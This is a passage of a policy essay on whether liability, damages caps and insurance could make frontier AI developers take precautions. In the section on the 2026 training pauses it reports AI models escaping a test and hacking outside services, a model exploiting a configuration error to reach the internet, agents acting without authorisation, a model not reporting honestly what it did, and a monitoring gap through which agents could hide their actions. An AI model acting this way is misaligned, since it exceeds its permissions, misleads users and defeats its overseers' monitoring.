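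The developer would pay its premium every year, whether or not an accident happened, so insurance would affect even executives who underestimate the danger or expect any judgment to be many years away. But the premium might be small compared with the prize. If the policy covered $200 billion and the chance of a total loss was one in a thousand each year, the insurer's expected payout would be $200 million a year. With a $1 trillion prize, raising the chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points would be worth the same amount. An insurer would have far more influence if it could prevent a model's release by refusing to cover it.

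Weil objects to any limit on liability, because the public would then bear the cost of the worst accidents. He thinks Price-Anderson makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Trout defends a limit on the grounds that every company's liability already stops at what it can pay, so a higher limit backed by insurance is an improvement. He argues that without any limit, the premiums would be unaffordable. He also suspects that raising the limit far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than to be more careful, which people who want the race to slow down might welcome.

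The $200 billion limit was far more than a startup could pay in 2024, but a company worth $1.3 trillion might be able to raise that much, in which case the limit would reduce its liability. It is also ten times what Trout later thought commercial insurers could cover, so most of the money would have to come from the developers' own mutual insurer or from the government.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, and Trout admits that charging riskier customers more and inspecting them regularly do not fully remove it. He expects insurers to do more when a single accident could ruin them. They would have to pool their money to offer such large policies, and because they would not be competing, they could fund safety research and share advice without losing customers. The nuclear industry offers some support for this. Its mutual insurer requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,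 which inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the executives had ignored. But the institute could threaten to involve a regulator with real power over the plants, and the utilities were not racing one another for a trillion-dollar prize.

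## The view that liability need not match the prize

Damages could change what a racing developer does even if they are far smaller than the value of winning. Developers seldom decide whether to race, and far more often make smaller decisions, such as whether to hire more testers, switch off a feature for teenagers or delay a launch by a week.

The standard law-and-economics account of care, applied to AI, implies that a fairly modest expected liability can justify many such steps even when the prize is vast. A precaution that takes money but no time barely changes the chance of winning (ΔP in the formula above is close to zero), so the prize drops out of the calculation. The developer then compares the money it would save by skipping the precaution with the extra damages it should expect, and it reaches the same answer whether the prize is $1 million or $1 trillion.

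### Paying for one precaution at a time

Ramakrishnan comes close to making this argument about frontier developers, although his examples weigh a precaution against its price and not against a lost chance of winning. In one of them, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million and cut the risk to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Since the developer can never lose more than its $5 billion, its costs under strict liability work out as follows:

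| Programme | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer would buy the basic programme, which has the lowest total cost. Although it can lose only a fortieth of the harm it might do, it still has a reason to halve the risk, however much it stands to gain from winning. The developer would not buy the comprehensive programme, which the public would want because it would prevent a further $1.8 billion of expected harm for another $190 million.

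Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a company could not pay in full. If the developer were sure that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would spend $50 million on the programme and expect to pay no damages. That would cost it less than the basic programme under strict liability. He adds that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his figures that incentive is too weak, because the programme costs $200 million and a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million. A company that could pay $100 billion would buy the comprehensive programme even under strict liability.

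None of these programmes takes any time. If a precaution delays a release or diverts staff and computing from research, the developer must also weigh its effect on the chance of winning the prize. With a $1 trillion prize, lowering that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point costs an expected $100 million, which is the most the developer in the example could expect to pay in damages.

Ramakrishnan also considers who argues for precautions inside a company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the executives that following best practice on testing and safeguards offers some protection against a ruinous judgment. He thinks lawyers would lose influence under strict liability, leaving more decisions to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to risk. That seems a little strong, since a lawyer could still point out that tests prevent accidents and therefore lawsuits.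 Still, lawyers know more than engineers about what a jury would call careless and less about whether a test prevents accidents. Either way, a general counsel's job includes worrying about damages, even when they would look trivial compared with the prize.

Financial penalties may also be the smaller part of the harm a lawsuit does to a company. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies, according to which companies fear damage to their reputation from litigation more than the penalties. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness must find out what the company knew and how it made its decision, and they have another reason to look if they hope for punitive damages. Several suits against OpenAI repeat the Raine family's allegation of rushed testing. One also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing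 short.

The two works behind that summary date from 1983 and 1993, and the later one concerns fraud. Customers have an obvious reason to leave a company that cheated them, but may not have one to leave a company whose model injured strangers, so reputation could be a weaker deterrent for the harms that matter most here.

Liability can even discourage testing. A test that uncovers a danger leaves a record, and if the developer releases the model anyway, that record could help a plaintiff win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will therefore investigate and disclose less, although society depends heavily on them to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly. This is a problem for the argument from single decisions, because testing is the precaution that people most often accuse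 racing developers of skipping. The same expected liability might persuade a company to add a warning label but discourage it from testing for another week.

### One bad ruling

A small award might also matter because of the ruling that comes with it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if the United States relies on tort law, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first substantive standards for AI. The facts of whichever cases came first would determine what those standards covered. Because "every month matters" in the competition with China, he fears that a single bad ruling could delay the American industry by far more than a month.

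Ball does not put this into a formula, but on this reasoning a larger prize makes a lawsuit harder to ignore. A ruling that slows a developer down lowers its chance of winning, so the loss from the ruling grows with the prize. If the prize is $1 trillion and the ruling cuts the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, the developer loses $10 billion in expected value, even if the award itself is only $10 million.

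The effect of a ruling depends on which developers it slows. A precedent that applied to every American developer would leave each about where it stood relative to the others, and only foreign rivals would gain. This is consistent with Ball's argument, since he is worried about the national industry, but it means that a developer racing mainly against other American companies has less to fear from such a precedent than he suggests. An order against a single company could also put it behind its American rivals. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A developer in a close race could fear an injunction, which orders a company to do or stop doing something, much more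 than an award of damages.

Fear of a judgment makes a company careful only if being careful makes the judgment less likely. Ball doubts that care reliably has this effect, because courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If a business used Manus and hurt somebody, he says, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. Δq would then be close to zero, because Anthropic would be almost as likely to face the judgment whether or not it had taken the precaution.

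Companies may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by avoiding liability rather than harm. In an earlier essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball says ride-sharing companies designed their businesses partly to minimise their exposure to tort claims. AI developers could similarly rewrite their contracts or lobby for legal protection.

Ball therefore disagrees with people who want to use liability to restrain the race. He considers tort law ill suited to governing frontier development. He proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to meet a higher standard of care. In return, these developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. He compares the developers to telephone companies, which are not liable to victims of fraud committed by phone.

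A reader who commented on the *Hyperdimensional* essay gave what is probably the best answer. When a careless developer injures a bystander who has no contract with it, somebody has to bear the loss. The developer could have spent more on safety far more easily than the bystander, so leaving the loss with the bystander gives the wrong party the incentive to prevent it. The reader added that if lawsuits cost too much, the remedy is to make them cheaper.

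Ball and his critics disagree less than this suggests. His proposed protection covers misuse by customers, and he accepts that OpenAI could and probably should face tort liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. He also concedes in the *Hyperdimensional* essay that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. The argument from single decisions has the same weakness, since it works best for harms that are common enough for a company to expect a claim.

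### After the chatbot lawsuits

Most public evidence of how developers respond to lawsuits concerns teenagers and chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The same week, the company announced several inexpensive protections, including a clearer reminder in every chat that the character was not a real person and a notice after an hour of continuous use. It took a more expensive step a year later, after a federal court had refused to dismiss Garcia's case. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, which meant withdrawing its main product from them. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users.

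Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. But regulatory pressure and the threat of lawsuits were not entirely separate, because California had just enacted a law on companion chatbots that, as Ramakrishnan notes, lets people sue over certain injuries.

OpenAI's response to the Raine family's suit followed a similar course. The family sued on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could set hours when their child could not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI would alert parents if it detected signs that the child was in acute distress. It also said it was developing a way to estimate users' ages.

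OpenAI did not say how much these changes cost, but Altman said in October that stricter handling of mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company planned to relax the restrictions.

These changes fit the argument from single decisions fairly well. Both companies gave up some revenue or some of their product's appeal, and neither had to delay training its next model. But newspapers covered the deaths widely and politicians were asking questions, so both companies might have made the same changes even if nobody had been able to sue. The speed of the announcements also suggests that some of the work began before the lawsuits.

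Even if publicity caused the first changes, liability could help spread them. Ramakrishnan observes that several developers now monitor chats for signs of distress. He suggests that a developer should not be immune from suit if it ignored a readily available safeguard of this kind and its model gave a suicidal user information that helped them die. Courts look at industry practice when they decide what counts as careless, so once a few companies adopt a precaution, it is riskier for the rest to go without it.

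### The pauses of 2026

The lawsuits had little to do with the race itself, but some events in 2026 were more closely related to it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A year earlier, Ball had accepted that liability was appropriate for an accident much like this one.

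On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". It did not mention liability. In another statement, OpenAI described the pause as keeping its promise to slow or stop development whenever it could not make a system safe enough.

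The pause was only partial. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. Still, OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models for dangerous behavior took additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. The monitoring covered only some of OpenAI's work, and a company has an interest in making its precautions sound burdensome, but that is still a significant amount of extra computing for the work it did cover.

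In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and again gave security as the reason. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

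Between these two dates, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them honestly what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain did not cite liability either. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke, so OpenAI was holding back while a rival moved ahead. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

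Sceptics can reply that these interruptions, of two weeks and 11 days, were short and had little to do with damages. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, since customers do not want an agent that lies about its work, and a developer does not want its own models roaming its research systems. The Florida lawsuit was pending, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Rai notes that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. A developer that expects its rivals to slow down loses less by slowing down itself.

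Nobody can show from public statements that the sceptics are wrong about the causes. But the length of the pauses matters less than they imply, because the argument from single decisions is about short delays. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, which shows that it would accept a delay of that length when it had enough reasons to. That counts against the idea that a developer in this race will never give up any time. It does not show how much fear of court judgments contributed to the decision, or whether that fear would have been enough on its own.

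The companies' silence about liability is weak evidence in either direction. An executive who feared a judgment would have little reason to say so, since a plaintiff's lawyer could read the statement to a jury. OpenAI did have reason to fear one. The Straits Times reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any that suffered losses now know whom to sue, though many may have suffered none.

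Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much the pauses improved safety. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If liability mainly rewards precautions that a company can describe to a jury, it may lead companies to announce precautions more readily than they repair flaws. Separating the effect of liability from that of bad publicity would require comparing two developers that had similar accidents and similar press, only one of which faced a serious lawsuit.

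## How large a damages award can be

The awards in the examples so far range from $10 million for one death to $800 billion for a small risk of extinction. No American plaintiff has collected close to $800 billion. The largest payments over harmful products have come from settlements with state governments, and those payments were spread over many years. Jury verdicts attract more attention, but they are often reduced before they are paid.

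### Verdicts and settlements

The table separates what a jury awarded from what remained after appeal, and both from what a defendant agreed to pay.

| Case | Claimants | Jury verdict | After appeal | Settlement and payment period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and YouTube, mental health | One woman | $6 million (2026) | Companies plan to appeal | None |
| Philip Morris, one smoker's death | His widow, for his estate | $80.3 million (1999) | $80.3 million (2009) | None |
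| Johnson & Johnson, talcum powder | 22 women | $4.69 billion (2018) | $2.12 billion (2020) | None |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, punitive damages only | More than 32,000 people | $5 billion (1994) | $507.5 million (2008) | None |
| Anthropic, pirated books | Owners of rights in 482,460 works | None | None | $1.5 billion (2026), about 2 years |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | US government, five states, local governments | None | None | $20.8 billion (2016), up to 18 years |
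| Opioids, three distributors and Johnson & Johnson | Most states, thousands of local governments | None | None | Up to $26 billion (2022), up to 18 years |
| Cigarettes | 46 states | None | None | About $206 billion (1998), first 25 years |

Without punitive damages, the award for a single injury is usually small. An Oregon jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation for the death of Jesse Williams, who had smoked three packs of Marlboros a day for most of his life and died of lung cancer. It added $79.5 million to punish Philip Morris for deceiving him about the danger. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* puts Meta's profit at $165 million a day, so the $6 million verdict over Instagram and YouTube is less than an hour's profit for the company.

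Very large verdicts sometimes partly survive appeal. In a suit by women who blamed asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder for their ovarian cancer, a Missouri appeals court cut the jury's award by more than half, which still left almost $100 million for each woman.

The award may also be a small part of what an accident costs the company responsible. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion cleaning up after the 1989 spill, at least $900 million on restoring natural resources, $303 million on voluntary settlements and $125 million on a criminal fine and restitution. The $507.5 million in punitive damages was roughly an eighth of Exxon's total costs of nearly $4 billion. BP's costs from Deepwater Horizon reached about $65 billion, three times its settlement with the governments. An AI accident might leave nothing comparable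 for the developer to clean up, and most of the deterrence would then have to come from damages.

Damages also don't rise in proportion to the number of victims. Opioid overdoses killed nearly 500,000 Americans between 1999 and 2019, yet the $26 billion settlement amounts to about $52,000 per death. The comparison is rough, because the states were suing over their own costs, other companies settled separately, and many of the dead had taken illegal drugs. But even if the total is doubled to allow for the other settlements, the amount per death is about a hundredth of the $10 million at which regulators value a life. A developer estimating what it would owe for a mass accident could reasonably expect to pay far less per death than that $10 million.

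Only the tobacco settlement exceeds a tenth of a $1 trillion prize. At a 5% discount rate, its $206 billion would have been worth about $116 billion at the start if the companies had paid it in 25 equal yearly instalments. The actual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work rather like a tax on future customers, and they continue after the first 25 years.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

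States have broad discretion over punitive damages (Congressional Research Service, 2007), but the Constitution's due process guarantee forbids "grossly excessive" awards. The Supreme Court began to define that phrase in a case about a repainted car.

Ira Gore paid about $40,000 for a new BMW and later discovered that the company had repainted it without telling him. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected even that amount, 500 times the loss, in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. Alabama's maximum penalty was $2,000, so BMW had no fair warning that it might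 owe millions.

The jury's verdict led BMW to promptly begin disclosing every repair, however minor, nationwide. This did not persuade the justices that such a large award was necessary, since a smaller one might have had the same effect.

The best-known limit comes from *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car crash, and his insurer, State Farm, went to trial instead of settling for the $50,000 his policy covered. State Farm lost and at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above $50,000. Campbell and his wife sued the insurer and were awarded $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's Supreme Court justified the punitive damages partly on the grounds that State Farm was enormously wealthy and would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases.

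The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It declined to set a firm maximum but said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages equal to them may be the most the Constitution allows. The Utah court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million, nine times the compensatory damages.

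The one-in-50,000 argument was a version of the 1/p rule, which would have multiplied the Campbells' $1 million by 50,000. The justices thought the chance of escaping punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. *Gore* allows a higher ratio if an injury is hard to detect, but mentions this alongside cases in which the plaintiff lost very little. A developer whose model had injured thousands of people could argue that their injuries were neither hard to detect nor small.

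*Exxon* was a maritime case, and federal judges make maritime law themselves, so the justices did not need to rely on the Constitution. They limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensatory damages, which ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Overturns $2.5B in Exxon Punitives, Sets 1-1 Ratio* gives as $507.5 million. They worried mainly that juries were unpredictable. In one study of state trials, the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62, but the mean was 2.90 because some juries had awarded very large multiples.

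This lower limit does not bind state courts in ordinary tort cases, and the reasoning behind it might not help a developer in an AI race. The justices stressed that Exxon had been reckless without acting from malice or for profit. A developer that cut testing short to beat a rival would have acted for gain, which they treated as worse.

Applied to two sizes of harm, these ratios give the following totals, including compensatory damages:

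| Punitive ratio | Source of the ratio | Total for a $100 million harm | Total for a $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Median jury award in the study | $162 million | $16.2 billion |
| 1 | *Exxon*, and *State Farm* for substantial losses | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 3 | Commonest limit in 2008 among states that used a ratio | $400 million | $40 billion |
| 9 | Highest single-digit ratio | $1 billion | $100 billion |

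A developer planning for a $10 billion harm should probably expect an award nearer $20 billion than $100 billion. Courts would surely consider $10 billion in compensatory damages substantial, and judges rarely see punitive claims of this size. Some states also try to keep juries from ruining a defendant. Under Maryland's standard jury instructions, quoted in *Exxon*, punitive damages should deter a defendant but should not be designed to bankrupt it.

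For near-miss cases, even the highest ratio in the table would remove most of what Weil wants developers to pay. In his imagined clinical trial, which caused $10 million of harm, he would set punitive damages at $2 billion. A ratio of nine allows $90 million. In the extinction example, in which one accident caused $100 million of harm, the same ratio would cut punitive damages from $80 billion to $900 million, a reduction of almost 99%.

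### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the case over Jesse Williams's death, is a further obstacle to Weil's proposal. The lawyer for Williams's widow had asked the jury to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon in the previous 40 years. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring "strangers to the litigation". The company has no chance to show, for instance, that one of those strangers knew smoking was dangerous, and the jury can only guess how many of them there are and how badly they were hurt.

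Jurors may still treat harm to other people as evidence that the company's conduct was especially reprehensible, and punish it more severely for endangering them, but they may not punish it for those people's injuries. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction*, a law article, calls this distinction arguably contradictory. A juror probably could not be sure of applying it correctly.

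Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the award on a state procedural ground, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal without deciding whether a ratio of nearly 100 was too high. A very large ratio can therefore survive appeal, but a developer's lawyers could avoid the company's procedural mistake.

*Williams* interprets "potential harm" as harm that might have happened to the person suing, but a plaintiff in a near-miss case would be asking the jury to count potential harm almost entirely to other people. In the extinction example, the plaintiff's own share of the $80 billion expected loss is $10, for a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life worth $10 million.

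Weil's supporters could answer that some of the reasons given in *Williams* do not apply. A company might be punished repeatedly for the same injuries because injured smokers can bring their own lawsuits, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that never happened. The developer could also call its own experts to dispute the risk estimate. But guesswork is a much more serious worry for human extinction than for smoking, because juries have no record of past human extinctions to consult.

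A court could instead count the whole loss that the plaintiff might have suffered, without reducing it for the low odds. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), several justices compared punitive damages with what the plaintiffs would have lost if the defendant's scheme had succeeded. A near-miss plaintiff could argue that the potential harm was death, valued at $10 million. At a ratio of nine, that would support $90 million in punitive damages, or $9 billion for 100 plaintiffs. But TXO had deliberately schemed against the plaintiffs, and a court might well refuse to treat a one-in-a-million accident the same way.

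Such evidence would most probably move an award towards the top of the usual range. A jury that learned of a serious risk to the public might choose a ratio of six or nine instead of one, which could add billions to the award after a large accident. It would add far less after the modest harms that Weil relies on.

A statute could remove some of these obstacles. If a legislature announced in advance how much a developer would owe for creating a given risk, the developer would have fair notice, and a court applying *Gore* would have a penalty to compare with the award. But the Constitution binds state legislatures as well as state courts, so a statute could not authorise grossly excessive punishment.

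State borders could also limit an award. Under *Gore*, a state may not punish a company for lawful conduct elsewhere or impose its own policy on the whole country. If California could consider only the danger to its own 39 million residents, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be valued at $390 million instead of $80 billion.

Congress can make policy for the whole country, and it already lets plaintiffs collect three times their losses in some antitrust and patent cases. It could also have the government collect a penalty from the developer for the risk itself, so that no private plaintiff would be seeking punishment on behalf of strangers. This penalty would be closer to a tax on risk than to tort damages. It seems the safest way around *Williams*, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

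The Supreme Court could also change these limits. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas argued in their *State Farm* dissents that the Constitution does not restrict the size of punitive damages, but for now a developer's lawyers can rely on the majority opinion.

### What AI developers have paid

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024 over its use of pirated books to train Claude. The settlement is the largest recovery ever in a copyright case, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). A judge approved it on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026), and several people have appealed. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, from $300 million in October 2025 to a last payment in September 2027, according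 to Silicon Canals.

According to Fortune (2026), authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 a book and have claimed about 91% of the books. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000, without proof of loss, for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. The theoretical maximum for 482,460 works was therefore about $72 billion, and Anthropic settled for 2% of that.

*Bartz* is probably the best evidence that a statute can make small, hard-to-measure losses expensive for an AI developer. But the settlement equals only about 0.11% of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. It was also a penalty for how the company obtained its training data, which has little to do with whether it tests its models for long enough.

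A much larger claim against OpenAI failed. Elon Musk, who helped found the company, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose and sought more than $100 billion for its nonprofit arm. He also asked the court to remove Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so an award of the size Musk sought would have exceeded a tenth of its value. A developer could reasonably fear such a lawsuit, but this one did not concern injuries caused by AI.

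Lawsuits over deaths involving chatbots have so far produced settlements and preliminary rulings but no known award of damages, so the size of such an award is still unknown. Character.AI and Google settled with two of the families without disclosing the terms or admitting liability, The Nation reports. The Raine family's case against OpenAI had not reached a decision on fault or causation by early 2026, according to a review on the legal site Mondaq.

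If other courts agree with one of those rulings, frontier developers could owe damages for accidents involving products that they did not design or sell. Megan Garcia, who sued over her son's death, alleged that Google had built the language model underlying Character.AI's chatbot. The court allowed her to pursue Google as the maker of a defective component, according to the risk-analysis company Moody's. Many businesses build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these businesses may be far too poor to share the cost of damages.

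More families are suing. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that OpenAI was already fighting more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harms in March 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another mother's claim. The legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

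If 20 such suits each ended in a $10 million award, OpenAI would owe $200 million. Even with punitive damages of nine times that amount added, the total would be $2 billion. Social media companies face far more claims. Moody's counts more than 2,700 lawsuits over the design of social media and gaming platforms. At $6 million each, those lawsuits would cost over $16 billion.

Not every plaintiff is likely to win $6 million. Each has to show that a particular feature caused their injury, and defendants can point to earlier mental illness or other causes. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had designed an addictive product, because state law required a physical injury. A chatbot developer could use the same argument against users who suffered delusions but no bodily harm.

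### Caps and shields

Legislatures can limit awards to far less than the Constitution allows. When the Supreme Court decided *Exxon* in 2008, Colorado generally limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensatory damages, and Ohio to twice that amount. Other states set a maximum in dollars. If a developer caused $10 billion in harm, the total award would be at most $20 billion under Colorado's ratio and $30 billion under Ohio's.

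A small fine can also weaken the case for a large award, even if the legislature meant the fine to make companies more careful. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer ordered to pay billions in punitive damages for similar conduct could cite that figure, as BMW cited Alabama's $2,000 penalty. Its victims could reply that the fine is for breaking safety and disclosure rules, while the award is for injuring people.

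Ramakrishnan finds that most new and proposed laws on AI developers' liability respond to harms such as suicides involving chatbots. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would treat certain AI systems as products, so victims could sue for defective design or inadequate warnings and, in some cases, could sue without proving carelessness. The Mondaq review describes the act's passage as uncertain. The act would settle whether software counts as a product, which would probably do more to help victims win cases than to increase the size of each award.

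Section 230, which protects internet companies, may be of limited use to AI developers. Moody's expects it to help mainly where a system passes on other people's content, and much less where the system writes the harmful material itself. It would therefore do little to protect a developer whose model gives a user dangerous advice or writes a computer worm.

An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on safety, security and transparency. OpenAI supported the bill, which was still before the legislature in April 2026.

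Under the threshold, a developer that carelessly injured 99 people could owe them all damages, but one that injured 100 might owe nothing. In the formula, D would fall to zero just as the harm became comparable to the prize. Victims could still recover if they proved recklessness, so the developer's liability would depend largely on whether a jury considered it reckless or merely careless to cut short a model's safety tests to beat a rival.

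## How much of an award a developer could pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how firms behave when they could not pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 2% risk of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would halve that risk. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose no more than $1 billion, so it takes only as much care as if the harm were $1 billion. Halving the risk would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it does not take the precaution.

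The firm also has little reason to insure itself. Full insurance would cost at least $200 million, the insurer's expected payout. Without insurance the firm expects to lose only $20 million, so the other $180 million of the premium would pay for harm to others that the firm could not cover itself. Shavell therefore expected such firms to buy too little insurance or none. The firm gains nothing from making an accident less severe unless it can bring the harm below $1 billion. A safety system that cut the damage from $10 billion to $3 billion would still leave it bankrupt.

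*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, tests whether real firms behave like this by studying oil and gas producers in Texas. Many of them were tiny, and one that polluted groundwater or abandoned a leaking well could go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to buy a bond, under which an outside company promised to pay up to a fixed sum if the producer did not clean up. The rule took effect for each producer at its annual registration, so similar firms became subject to it in different months. Boomhower could therefore compare firms already under the rule with those not yet under it.

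About 5% of producers left the industry as soon as the rule reached them. Most were small firms, and many had poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. Environmental damage, including groundwater contamination, fell sharply. Small firms had apparently been risking damage that they could not pay for. In an ordinary lawsuit, a frontier developer is more like the large producers, since it can easily pay. It is like the small producers only if its models might do more damage than it could pay for.

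Trout considers the standard model too simple because it assumes that a company cares only about the assets it has now. Bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. A driller with one ageing well may have little future profit to lose, but a fast-growing AI company has a lot. Its owners may therefore fear a judgment far larger than the company's current assets.

### What insurers will cover

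Developers carry the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Trout says brokers expect these to cover most AI accidents seen so far, including chatbots that invent facts. Most of this cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the customer.

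Insurance may cover only part of the damages from a large accident, because policies usually limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it. In an example of Trout's, a company with a $5 million limit suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays $5 million in total. One flaw in a widely used model could injure thousands of people and still count as one error. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would leave developers uninsured for several of the catastrophes they warn about.

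Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the sums are small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each, or a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with writers whose books it pirated. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Hindustan Times that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A shortage is good for his business, but the low limits elsewhere suggest that he is right.

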